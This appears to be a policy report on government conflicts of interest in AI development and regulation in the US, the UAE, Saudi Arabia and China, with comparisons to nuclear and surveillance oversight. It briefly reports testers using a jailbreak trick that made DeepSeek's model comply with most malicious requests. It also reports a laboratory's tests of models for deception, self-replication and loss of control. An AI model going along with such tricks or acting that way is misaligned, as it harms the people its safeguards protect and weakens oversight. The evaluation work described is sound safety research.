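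According to Hindustan Times, the Force's charter names three vice chairs. One is Michael, whose department buys AI and who wrote the memo against Anthropic. Another is Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which investigates the companies. The third, Scott Kupor, runs the government's personnel office, which blocked Claude after Trump's order in February. Lin later held that the office had acted unlawfully.

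The Force has 120 days to report on matters including standards for advanced models, the possible harms of too much regulation, and whether laboratories should have to tell the government about security breaches. Officials who buy from and investigate the companies may know about unpublished faults, so there is a case for including these officials. But Ferguson will help plan American leadership in AI while his agency investigates the companies expected to deliver it. The Force can only make recommendations. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that Congress has not authorised its strategy.

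### Whether passive shares would remove the conflict

Supporters of public stakes mainly want the public to share in AI's profits. Joseph Blasi, who teaches corporate governance at Rutgers University, argues that it should because companies built AI with public data, research and infrastructure. Supporters can also point out that the government already taxes corporate profits at 21 per cent, so it gains when AI companies do well. A 5 per cent stake would add to this interest, which every government has.

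The US government already has a financial interest in AI companies because it taxes their profits, but owning shares would be different. If a safety decision drove OpenAI's customers to a competitor, the government could still tax the competitor's profits, but its OpenAI shares would lose value. A public share price also changes every day, so journalists could link a fall to a particular decision by a regulator.

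Supporters might add that owning shares gives a government a financial reason to want safe models, since a disaster would also lower the share price. But the government can lose no more than the value of its shares, $42.6 billion in the OpenAI example, and a catastrophe could cost the public far more. The fear of losing that money would therefore not make a government cautious enough, although a good government would also worry about the harm itself.

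Passive shares are meant to stop the government from running the company. The Intel deal gave the government no seat on the board, and Intel said the government would vote with the board on most matters. Non-voting shares would limit the state's control further, but they would gain or lose just as much when the price moved, so the state's interest as a regulator would not change. China's special management shares, by contrast, give the state influence through a very small stake.

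Giving up control could even make matters worse. Lin and colleagues' study of Chinese apps suggests that any state stake makes regulators more forgiving, but only a large one lets the state discipline managers. If the same holds in the United States, a non-voting stake would make regulators more forgiving while giving the government very little power to discipline managers.

An independent fund would help more. Hill and Menke propose a permanent federal fund that a trust would manage, instead of a one-off fund that the government gradually spends. If the trustees had fixed terms and took no orders from ministers, the official who reviewed a model would not also be responsible for the investment. But the reviewer would still know that the government owned 5 per cent of OpenAI, and the president would still want the fund to do well.

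The trustees could weaken that interest further by gradually selling the AI shares and buying shares across the whole stock market. A ruling on one model would then hardly affect the fund, but the public would give up much of the gain from AI that made the idea attractive. Anthropic's proposed tax on AI companies would keep more of that gain without tying the government to any one company's share price, though the government would still profit from the industry's growth.

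Investors might expect the government to regulate leniently if it owns shares, whatever their legal form. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Reuters that a government stake could reassure investors nervous about future regulation. He also warned that other countries could demand stakes before letting the companies into their markets. Emirati state-backed investors already hold shares in US AI laboratories.

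## The United Arab Emirates as developer, investor and regulator

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates. Abu Dhabi, the richest, does most of the AI building and investing, and its ruler, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, is also the country's president. Much of the money comes through MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, also chairs a company that builds AI models and the council that sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy.

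| Body | Level | What it does | Who leads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Technology Research Council | Abu Dhabi | Its Technology Innovation Institute trains the Falcon models | Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, chairman; Faisal Al Bannai, secretary general |
| Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI | Abu Dhabi | Trains the K2 models | Khaldoon Al Mubarak, chair of trustees |
| G42 | Company | Builds data centres and AI models | Sheikh Tahnoon, chairman; Peng Xiao, chief executive |
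| MGX | Company | Invests in AI companies and data centres | Sheikh Tahnoon, chairman; Khaldoon Al Mubarak, vice chair |
| AI and Advanced Technology Council | Abu Dhabi | Sets AI policy and directs investment and research | Sheikh Tahnoon, chairman; Sheikh Khaled, vice-chairman |
| AI and Data Authority | Federal | Sets AI standards for federal bodies and runs AI platforms | Omar Al Olama, the AI minister |
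| Cybersecurity Council | Federal | Drafts national cybersecurity policy | Mohamed Al Kuwaiti |

### The same people on both sides

Sheikh Tahnoon is the president's younger brother, according to Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan* lists board meetings he has chaired at G42, MGX, the state holding company ADQ and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund. According to IHC's *Our Leadership*, he has been National Security Adviser since 2016 and has chaired the conglomerate IHC and First Abu Dhabi Bank. Gulf Business' *HH Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed Al Nahyan* estimates that the bodies he chairs control more than $1.4 trillion.

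The AI and Advanced Technology Council drives AI regulation in Abu Dhabi and also leads funding, investment and research programmes, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *UAE President issues resolution reconstituting Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*. On 6 October 2026 Sheikh Tahnoon chaired a meeting where the council reviewed its work on open AI models and a large computing campus (WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs meeting of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* (2026)). Thirteen days later he chaired a meeting of MGX's board, which noted strong revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic (WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026* (2026)). Khaldoon Al Mubarak, Peng Xiao and Jassem Al Zaabi attended both meetings.

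At least seven of the AI council's eleven members also help run a body that builds models or invests in their makers. Besides Sheikh Tahnoon and those three, they are Sheikh Khaled, Faisal Al Bannai and Sultan Al Jaber. ATRC's *Executive Board* listed Al Jaber in 2024 as a board member of the research council behind Falcon. Khaldoon Al Mubarak also runs Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, according to Middle East AI News' *Two new members added to Abu Dhabi AI and technology council*. The council that makes AI policy therefore includes senior representatives of G42 and of the organisations behind Falcon and K2.

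The research council's founding law, published in Abu Dhabi Government's *The Official Gazette* (2020), gives it a similar mixture of duties. It proposes research policy, drafts the standards for approving and funding research contracts, runs research programmes and can found companies. It must report every three months to the Executive Council, Abu Dhabi's government. In 2020 Sheikh Khaled chaired the research council and his father chaired the Executive Council. By February 2025 Sheikh Khaled was chairing both, according to Aletihad's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed chairs Advanced Technology Research Council board meeting* (2025), so he now receives reports from a body he leads. The law requires an external auditor only for the accounts, and the research council's board appoints the auditor and sets the fee.

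### How near the frontier the models are

The largest Falcon model with published training figures is Falcon 180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute released in 2023. It has 180 billion parameters and was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens of text, so its training took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Later Falcon models were smaller. The university's K2-V2, released in December 2025, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 12 trillion tokens, which took roughly 5 × 10^24 operations. Public estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, are about four times the K2-V2 figure, and the threshold in California's law is 20 times that figure.

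Operations are only a rough guide to capability, because better data and longer reasoning can make a small model much more capable. The university made this claim about K2 Think, a reasoning model that it launched with G42 in September 2025 and built on Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese model. Researchers at ETH Zurich in Switzerland soon replied that the published scores overstated the model's ability. They found that some test questions had also appeared in its training data and that the comparisons with rival models were unfair. They could check the scores because the university had released the model openly. No Emirati authority is known to have published a similar check.

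Neither family appears to be at the frontier, but the state plans to rely on its models. The research council has a $200 million fund meant partly to speed up the adoption of Falcon, which Al Bayan's *خالد بن محمد بن زايد يترأس اجتماع مجلس أبحاث التكنولوجيا المتطورة* (2024) describes as a model the UAE launched to support government services. The Technology Innovation Institute also supplies technology for military and security decisions. Dubai's crown prince, who is the federal defence minister, saw a demonstration of it at a research council meeting in October 2026, which the AI minister also attended, according to WAM's *Hamdan bin Mohammed attends Advanced Technology Research Council meeting in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

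### MGX's stakes in foreign developers

MGX, which G42 and Mubadala founded in 2024, owns shares in three competing frontier developers (Semafor, *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic*, 2026). The table lists its main investments in AI companies, mostly from Varghese, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026). The sums are the totals each company raised, and MGX supplied only part of them.

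| Company | Main product | MGX's investment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude models | Co-led a $30 billion round, joined a $65 billion round and bought more at the stock market listing |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Co-led a $122 billion round |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Grok models | Joined a $20 billion round |
| Databricks | Software for building business AI | Joined a $5 billion round |
| Isomorphic Labs | AI for drug discovery | Joined rounds of $2.1 billion and $5 billion |

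MGX and its partners also own the American company Aligned Data Centers and plan a computing campus in France with Mistral. MGX has a stake in TikTok's American joint venture, according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s first board meeting of 2026* (2026).

The US government was only discussing stakes of this kind in 2026, while MGX's Anthropic shares alone showed an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on 19 November. The shares must be worth more than the gain, so a 10 per cent fall in Anthropic's price would cost MGX over $2 billion. Abu Dhabi also wants to run the world's first "fully AI-native government" by 2027, so its officials will have to decide which models are safe enough for public services. Rejecting Claude would hurt an investment that the AI council's chairman oversees, and rejecting Falcon would embarrass the council's vice-chairman. Because these interests conflict,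 an outsider could not predict which model a biased decision would favour.

MGX also has obligations to investors outside the state. In July 2026 it closed a $49 billion fund with money from Asia, Europe, the Middle East and North America (NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*). A government may choose to give up some of its own profit for safety, but it would find it harder to justify lower returns to foreign investors.

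The stakes might also influence the foreign companies. Anthropic at first refused Gulf money on national security and moral grounds, according to Semafor, and later changed its mind. The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX touts participation in Anthropic's $65bn Series H funding* (2026) reports that Anthropic defended strict American controls on chip exports in 2025. The UAE badly wants those chips. A company that expects to raise more money has some reason not to annoy a large backer, though there is no public evidence that MGX has asked Anthropic to soften its position, and a minority shareholder may have little power to make it do so.

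### The rules, and who could withdraw a model

The UAE had no general AI law as of about September 2026, according to Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority*. Its national AI charter calls for transparency, safety and human oversight but is not binding. A federal data protection law took effect in January 2022, but the government has not issued the regulations needed to implement it. The law also excludes government data and the government authorities that process personal data, so it may not apply to a public body that trains a model.

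Two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market, have their own data protection laws and regulators. The Dubai zone added rules for autonomous systems in 2023. A company that uses such a system to process personal data must tell people about it and meet extra requirements for riskier uses. These are probably the country's most specific binding rules on AI, but they apply only to businesses connected to the zone and mainly protect personal data. A company could comply with them while offering a model that helps someone make a weapon, as long as the model didn't use personal data.

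In June 2026 the federal government merged three bodies into the AI and Data Authority. According to the announcement in Dubai City Guide, the authority will propose legislation, set standards and ensure compliance, but it will also run AI platforms and try to increase the digital economy's share of national income. Its stated power to ensure compliance covers federal bodies, and Mondaq warns against assuming that it can regulate private companies. Falcon's developer and the university behind K2 both belong to Abu Dhabi, so they also seem to fall outside this power.

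If Falcon turned out to be dangerous, the Executive Council, which supervises the research council and can change its functions, would have the clearest power to withdraw it. The ruler could also intervene. The AI council calls itself Abu Dhabi's "supreme authority" for AI projects, so it could presumably stop one, although recalling a model is not among its published duties. The Cybersecurity Council might object to a security flaw, but it does not appear to have a published power to ban a model for other dangers. Sheikh Khaled chairs both the Executive Council and Falcon's parent organisation, and is vice-chairman of the AI council.

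No Emirati authority is publicly known to have ordered a state developer to withdraw a model. Such an order would have limited effect on Falcon and K2, which anyone can download. The institute could take Falcon off its own website, but it could not delete copies that other people had saved. The decision to release a model openly therefore matters far more than any power to recall it, and the UAE has no public rule on who makes that decision or what tests a model must pass.

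### Speed and its critics

Emirati officials see the closeness of these institutions as an advantage. The Technology Innovation Institute's announcement of a new policy centre with the World Economic Forum praised the country's "strong link between research, policy and execution" (WAM's *Technology Innovation Institute, WEF announce ‘Abu Dhabi Centre for Frontier Technologies’* (2026)). A small group that controls the money, the laboratories and the rules can settle in one meeting questions that could take a European government years. The people who run the laboratories can also explain the technology directly to those in power. In WAM's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026), the Cabinet's secretary general says the government has updated 90 per cent of federal legislation and insists that faster regulation must still strengthen constitutional safeguards.

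The government also has a good argument for owning some models. The US order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models in June 2026 showed how quickly a country can lose access to a system it depends on. That risk is a reason to build Falcon, but it doesn't explain why Falcon's chairman should also supervise it.

Critics of Gulf governments object that nobody outside the circle can challenge its decisions. The UAE bans political parties, its Federal National Council is mostly advisory, and journalists who criticise the rulers risk prison. Japan's parliament set up an inquiry with legal powers after Fukushima, and the US court in the Anthropic case ruled against the government. Neither seems likely in Abu Dhabi. G42 is also helping to shape how the country makes its laws. One of its companies, Presight, worked with the Cabinet's secretariat on a white paper about an AI system that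 would monitor the effects of laws and propose amendments, according to WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026).

An older case supports the critics. In December 2019 the New York Times reported that American officials considered ToTok, a popular messaging app linked to G42, to be a spying tool of the Emirati government. ToTok's makers denied it. Google and Apple removed the app from their stores, but no Emirati regulator is known to have acted against it. Nobody has proved the allegation in court, so the case is weak evidence that ToTok was a spying tool. Still, it suggests that when the state has an interest in a product, resistance comes from abroad rather than from its own regulators.

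The case for speed is incomplete. The same small group could stop a dangerous model within a day, which few democracies could do, but outsiders have no record of it stopping anything and no way to learn what warnings it has received.

### American chips as an outside check

The strongest restraint on Emirati developers comes from the United States. Since October 2023, exporters have needed an American licence to send the most advanced AI chips to the UAE. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided it met strict security and reporting requirements. At a third of their rated speed, that many chips would take about six weeks to perform 10^26 operations, so the licence could in principle give G42 enough computing power to train a frontier model.

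The US government has imposed conditions on G42, even though the company's chairman is the UAE's own National Security Adviser. Under this pressure, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems and sold its holdings in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The United States had leverage because G42 could not buy equally good chips elsewhere.

But the conditions are mainly meant to keep chips and model weights away from China. They govern where the chips are, who can use them and how well the owner protects them. As far as is publicly known, they do not require G42 to test its models for dangerous capabilities, publish the results or withdraw a model that fails. They also do little to restrict how Emirati agencies use AI on people inside the country, or to restrict small models that need few advanced chips.

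The United States is not a neutral inspector either, because it wants to sell chips and its AI companies want Emirati investment. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that, days before Trump's inauguration in 2025, investors backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company partly owned by the Trump family. The company denied that the deal bought any influence over policy. Even if that is right, a check that depends on a foreign president's licensing decisions can disappear whenever his priorities change.

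### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has gone further than the UAE in dividing the roles, at least formally. Its data and AI authority, SDAIA, developed the Arabic-language model ALLaM while also enforcing the country's personal data law. If SDAIA had trained ALLaM on personal data unlawfully, it would have had to investigate itself. In 2025 the state-owned company HUMAIN took over ALLaM, so SDAIA no longer regulates its own main model. HUMAIN has also invested in xAI, as Semafor notes. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both HUMAIN and SDAIA's board, so he still has a conflict of interest, although SDAIA's staff no longer have to judge their colleagues' work.

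## How China regulates state-owned and party-linked developers

China has binding rules for AI and a national regulator that can keep a chatbot off the market, both of which the UAE lacks. State-owned developers must follow the rules when they offer services to the public. But the Communist Party controls the regulator, and the party-state owns, funds or holds shares in many of the developers.

### A regulator inside the Party

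DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) explains that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is one organisation with two names. It writes rules, grants licences and fines companies under its state name, while its party name designates it as the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. In 2018 the cabinet's list of government bodies placed the CAC under the Party's Central Committee, outside the cabinet system. Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China* reports that Zhuang Rongwen, who became the CAC's director that year, was also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department.

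The commission's work covers ideological control, economic development and defence in cyberspace, and the CAC turns the commission's decisions into rules (Acharya 2026). The CAC therefore restricts AI on behalf of leaders who also want Chinese AI to succeed.

Outsiders learn little about how the CAC makes decisions. In 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company DiDi $1.2 billion and withheld the full decision, citing national security. At the time, it published neither a budget nor the annual disclosure report required of ministries, and DigiChina found no lawsuits against the central body. A Harbin court held in 2019 that nobody could sue the city's branch as an administrative agency, although Shanghai's branch apparently accepted being a defendant in a case a year later. A company that the CAC wrongly refuses to approve therefore has uncertain remedies, and someone who suspects that it wrongly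 approved a state developer's model probably has none.

### What a public chatbot has to pass

The main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. The Library of Congress' *China* (2023) reports that the CAC issued them jointly with six other central regulators, including the economic planning commission and the science ministry, both of which promote AI. According to the privacy research group FPF, the final text added three articles that favour business. One requires the state to place "equal emphasis on development and security".

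Any service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which officials take to include most public chatbots, must undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The provider tests its own model and submits the results to the CAC's provincial branch, which reviews them before the central office does. Filing works as a licence, because the provider cannot properly launch until the authorities accept it. An app built on a model that has already passed needs only a lighter local registration.

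A technical standard requires the provider to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. At least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. By the end of 2024, the CAC had recorded 302 services as having completed the process.

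Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content with one label that people can see or hear and another, hidden in the file's metadata, that identifies the provider. Platforms that distribute the content must check for the hidden label.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, covers AI for the first time. Its new article commits the state to supporting algorithms, training data and computing power, and calls for risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it sets no test that models must pass. The amendment raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million), a small sum for a large developer.

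### Models that the public never uses

The 2023 Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. Article 2, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, excludes companies, research institutes and public cultural bodies that develop and use generative AI but do not offer it to the public there.

This exclusion leaves a large gap in the regulation of state developers. A state telephone company could train a model to run its network, a ministry could use one to sort citizens' complaints, and a laboratory could train one with dangerous knowledge of chemistry for its own staff, all without having to file it under the Measures. The exclusion applies equally to private companies, but government bodies are more likely to build models only for their own use.

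Article 2 also gives precedence to other state rules on news publishing, film and the arts, according to Sidley's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Party newspapers and broadcasters work in these fields, so some of their AI use may fall under rules that the propaganda authorities write.

### The developers

The state most closely controls developers that are central state-owned enterprises, such as China Telecom and China Mobile. A government commission, SASAC, holds the state's shares in both companies, and the Party chooses their leaders. China Telecom's largest openly released model in 2024, TeleChat2-115B, has 115 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Training took roughly 7 × 10^24 operations, more than were used to train the UAE's largest Falcon model. China Mobile builds the Jiutian family of models.

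State-backed institutes do research and release models without having to make a profit. The Beijing Academy of AI, founded in 2018 with support from the science ministry and the Beijing city government, built the Wu Dao models and runs FlagEval, a platform that scores other developers' models. Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the Intern models and also runs a testing platform. The institutes' scores do not decide whether a model may launch.

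Party media have also begun to build AI models. In 2023 China Media Group and Shanghai AI Laboratory launched a model for making television and video. China Media Group is the state broadcaster and is led by the party's propaganda department.

Most of China's best-known models come from private companies, but the state has several ways to influence them. One is the special management share, a stake of about 1 per cent that carries unusual rights. Its purpose is control over content rather than profit. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1 per cent of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. One of the buyer's owners was the China Internet Investment Fund, which the CAC helped set up. The subsidiary ran ByteDance's news and video services, not its chatbot, Doubao, but the CAC still regulates a developer in which its own fund has an interest.

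### State money in DeepSeek and Zhipu

Ordinary state investment has grown much faster. More than 90 per cent of the money pledged in Chinese private equity in 2025 came from state-linked investors, up from just under 79 per cent in 2021, according to Chen (2026), *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*. DeepSeek, which develops a leading family of open models, took no outside investment in its early years but raised two very large rounds in 2026.

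| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | About 51 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| Value of the company | 400 billion yuan | 615.5 billion yuan |
| State investors' share of the money | 2% | 27% |
| National AI fund's contribution | 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |

The figures for the state's share of each funding round come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, as relayed in October by the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) cites company records that list China Mobile and China Telecom among the new investors. Both companies build competing models, so the state now has an interest in several rivals.

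The second-round investors together hold 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek. If state investors supplied 27 per cent of that round, they own about 4.7 per cent of the company through it, and the national fund's earlier stake brings the total to nearly 5 per cent, worth about 30 billion yuan, or $4.5 billion. The US government was reported to be discussing a similar stake in OpenAI, of 5 per cent.

These shares give the state little formal control. IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) calculates that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, keeps about 67 per cent. Most outside investors have no vote, but the national-level fund does, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. Lin and colleagues warned that small stakes like these bring leniency without control. But the Party can discipline a Chinese company without owning shares in it, as in November 2020, when the authorities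 halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a private financial company, at the last minute.

Zhipu, a developer founded by researchers from Tsinghua University, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The Straits Times' *China’s OpenAI rival Zhipu rises after $715 million IPO* reports that local government funds are among its backers, and that its backers' support helped it win contracts from state-owned enterprises. The state is therefore an investor in the company, a customer and its regulator. At the time of Zhipu's June shareholders' meeting, a fund connected with the national social security fund held 1.5 per cent of Zhipu's shares (6.69 million of 445.8 million), according to Zhipu's *于2026年6月22日举行之年度股东会投票表决结果* (2026). The notice names only shareholders who had to abstain from one vote, so the state's total holding may well be larger. Zhipu also plans to sell new shares in Shanghai,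 which requires approval from another state regulator.

### The regulator's own chatbot

In May 2024 a research institute under the CAC announced its own large language model. The institute had trained it on seven databases, according to Taipei Times (2024). Six mostly covered information technology and came from the CAC, and the seventh contained Xi Jinping Thought, the official name for Xi's political philosophy. The model could answer questions, outline reports, summarise texts and translate between Chinese and English. Zhuang reports in *China rolls out large language model AI based on Xi Jinping Thought* that the CAC called the system "secure and reliable" in a post by its own magazine.

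The institute was testing the model internally, so the 2023 Measures did not apply and it had no duty to file. If it had later offered the chatbot to the public, it would have had to submit its test results to the CAC, its parent body. The CAC would then have judged a product that it had already praised and that was trained largely on data it had supplied. Under the EU's telecoms code, a regulator in that position would not count as independent of the provider.

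The model was nowhere near the frontier, as far as outsiders can tell, and it probably posed little physical danger. The CAC would also have had strong reasons to be strict, because a chatbot that misquoted Xi would embarrass it far more than one that made an ordinary factual error. The conflict of interest would be more worrying if the model had a fault the Party cared less about, such as leaking users' questions. It is unclear whether the institute ever opened the model to the public, and the CAC does not appear to have published any test results.

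### Whether state developers get easier treatment

State developers go through filing. When the authorities cleared the first chatbots for general release on 31 August 2023, press reports named eight developers in Beijing and Shanghai. Two were state-backed, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the others included Baidu, ByteDance and Zhipu. China Mobile, which is state-owned, has since announced that its Jiutian language model also passed. These cases are good evidence that the state does not give its own public services a blanket exemption.

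The lists cannot show whether the tests are equally hard for everyone. They give the service, the developer and the date, but omit failed applications, how long each application took and what the model scored. If, hypothetically, 20 of 25 state applicants and 200 of 500 private ones passed, the state developers' pass rate would be twice as high, but the lists would show only 20 state services and 200 private ones. Researchers would need data on rejections to detect any favouritism.

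State control doesn't make a company immune from penalties. In September 2023 the CAC fined CNKI, China's main database of academic papers, 50 million yuan for unlawfully collecting personal information. China National Nuclear Corporation, a central state-owned enterprise, controls CNKI's parent company. The fine was about 3 per cent of CNKI's 2021 sales in China, while DiDi's was about 4.5 per cent of its yearly revenue. The two companies broke the law in different ways and DiDi had also angered the authorities, so the difference is weak evidence of how ownership affects penalties.

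Fewer penalties concern AI itself. The CAC reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, but it did not break that number down by owner. The cases local branches have described in detail tend to involve small private firms that offered chatbots without an assessment. There seems to be no published penalty against a central state-owned enterprise over a generative model. That could be because these companies break fewer rules, because they have fewer users to complain, or because officials settle such matters privately.

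The law itself is more lenient toward government bodies than toward state-owned companies. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, allows fines for companies that fail to protect their networks. If a state body fails to protect a government network, its superior orders it to correct the fault and disciplines the staff responsible. The law on personal information has a similar rule. A Chinese ministry therefore answers mostly to its own hierarchy, much as a German ministry does under Germany's AI law.

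Research on favouritism toward state companies has mainly covered fields other than AI. In pollution control, for example, several studies found that Chinese regulators charged or punished state companies less. On AI, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that Chinese regulators have been lenient toward the whole industry because the government wants it to grow. If she is right, a comparison of state and private developers could show almost no difference even though enforcement is weak.

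### Party discipline and audits

Defenders of the Chinese system can argue that the Party controls its own companies more tightly than any outside regulator could. Each central state-owned enterprise has a party committee that discusses major decisions before the board does. Party inspectors visit, the National Audit Office examines the accounts, and SASAC grades the managers every year. A state executive who ignores a rule can lose the job and go to prison, while a private executive who does so may lose money for the shareholders. In 2017 a court sentenced Chang Xiaobing, a former chairman of China Telecom, to six years for bribery.

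Lin and colleagues attribute the larger security improvements at companies with substantial state ownership to the state's power over managers, which gives this argument some support. If the Party ordered China Telecom to withdraw a model, the company would almost certainly obey faster than a Californian company would obey a court.

But discipline makes managers follow the Party's priorities, whatever they are. SASAC has urged central enterprises to adopt AI more quickly, so a manager who delays a model to run more tests may get a worse grade. Auditors look mainly for wasted or stolen money, and Chang's case concerned bribes. There is no public record of party inspectors punishing anyone for releasing an unsafe model. Fear of punishment could even reduce safety, because an engineer who finds a serious fault has good reason not to tell a boss whose career depends on the launch.

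The same system also oversees the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In 2022, the CAC's website offered the public two ways to challenge its conduct: a complaint about breaches of party discipline or a letter to the director. DigiChina could not determine whether the remedies normally available against a government agency applied to the CAC.

### Content and dangerous capabilities

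China strictly controls what chatbots say. The filing standard lists 31 risks, and the first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, damaging the country's image or promoting terrorism. The others concern discrimination, unfair business practices, the rights of individuals and accuracy in specialised services. None is directly about whether the model could help a novice make a pathogen, break into a power station's computers or evade its developer's control.

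A model can therefore satisfy the censors and still be easy to misuse. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models used for comparison. CAISI has its own conflict of interest because it belongs to a department that promotes American AI. It also tested a downloaded copy of the model rather than the chatbot that DeepSeek offers in China. But other researchers can repeat the tests because DeepSeek releases its models openly.

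The second version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance, lists assistance with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and loss of human control as risks of AI. The framework is not binding. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies also made voluntary safety commitments, including to test their models for risks before release.

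Most published testing for dangerous capabilities in China comes from the developers and institutes themselves. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory released an assessment of Chinese and American models covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception and self-replication. The laboratory set a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for unacceptable danger. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks.

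If the separation view is right, a state-backed builder should be reluctant to publish this kind of result, so the report is some evidence against that view. The evidence would be stronger if Shanghai AI Laboratory had found a serious danger in one of its own Intern models and held the model back, but no such case is publicly known. The laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network formed in 2025 that represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes. The network has no legal power to stop a release.

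The CAC could add questions about pathogens and cyberattacks to the filing tests for public services without waiting for a new law, and set a score above which a model may not launch. The tests would still not cover state developers' internal models, or dangers that appear before a model is filed. So far the CAC has not published such a threshold for any developer, so there is no way to know whether it would apply one to China Telecom as strictly as to DeepSeek.

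## Can outsiders oversee a secret and dangerous government programme?

Governments have let inspectors, judges or other agencies into nuclear weapons plants, germ laboratories, military aircraft programmes and intelligence services. Supporters of the exemption view nonetheless argue that outsiders cannot inspect a secret programme without putting its secrets at risk. The table shows what each overseer can see and whether anyone has to obey it.

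| Programme | Who inspects | Access | Do the findings bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear weapons sites | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency | Staff with security clearances, some of them living near the sites | No, but the energy secretary must answer in writing |
| US laboratories with dangerous pathogens | The health and agriculture departments | Entry to every registered laboratory, including military ones | Yes, they can suspend the work |
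| British military aircraft | Military Aviation Authority, inside the defence ministry | Aircraft, records and staff | Yes, it can withdraw approvals |
| British surveillance | Judicial commissioners, who are current or former senior judges | Warrant applications; their inspectors visit the agencies | Yes, a judge must approve the most intrusive warrants |
| US surveillance | A special court | Mostly what the government files | Yes |
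| US intelligence agencies | Inspectors general inside the government | Nearly all records | No |
| US counter-terrorism programmes | Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified records | No |

### Nuclear weapons sites

During the Cold War the US Department of Energy and its predecessors made nuclear weapons and also judged whether the work was safe. According to Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026), the government shielded the work from outside oversight to maximise production, and workers and nearby communities suffered serious harm. The association is an advocacy group, but the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, similarly reports in *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* that urgency about the nuclear deterrent had put production ahead of safety. Accidents at the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl civilian reactors then made lawmakers doubt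 that the Department could police itself, and in 1988 they created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board.

Congress let the Department keep its double role. The law still describes the energy secretary as "operator and regulator" of the sites, as a department official notes in the slides *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026). The Board can investigate, demand reports and publish recommendations, but it cannot make rules or impose fines. The secretary may reject a recommendation but must publish the reasons and send them to Congress.

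The Board's daily work is strong evidence that independent bodies can oversee secret programmes. Its resident inspectors watch the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons, and the Board publishes their weekly reports online. The law entitles the Board to any weapons information it needs and forbids it to disclose protected material. No leak of weapons secrets by its staff is publicly known, although the government might not announce one.

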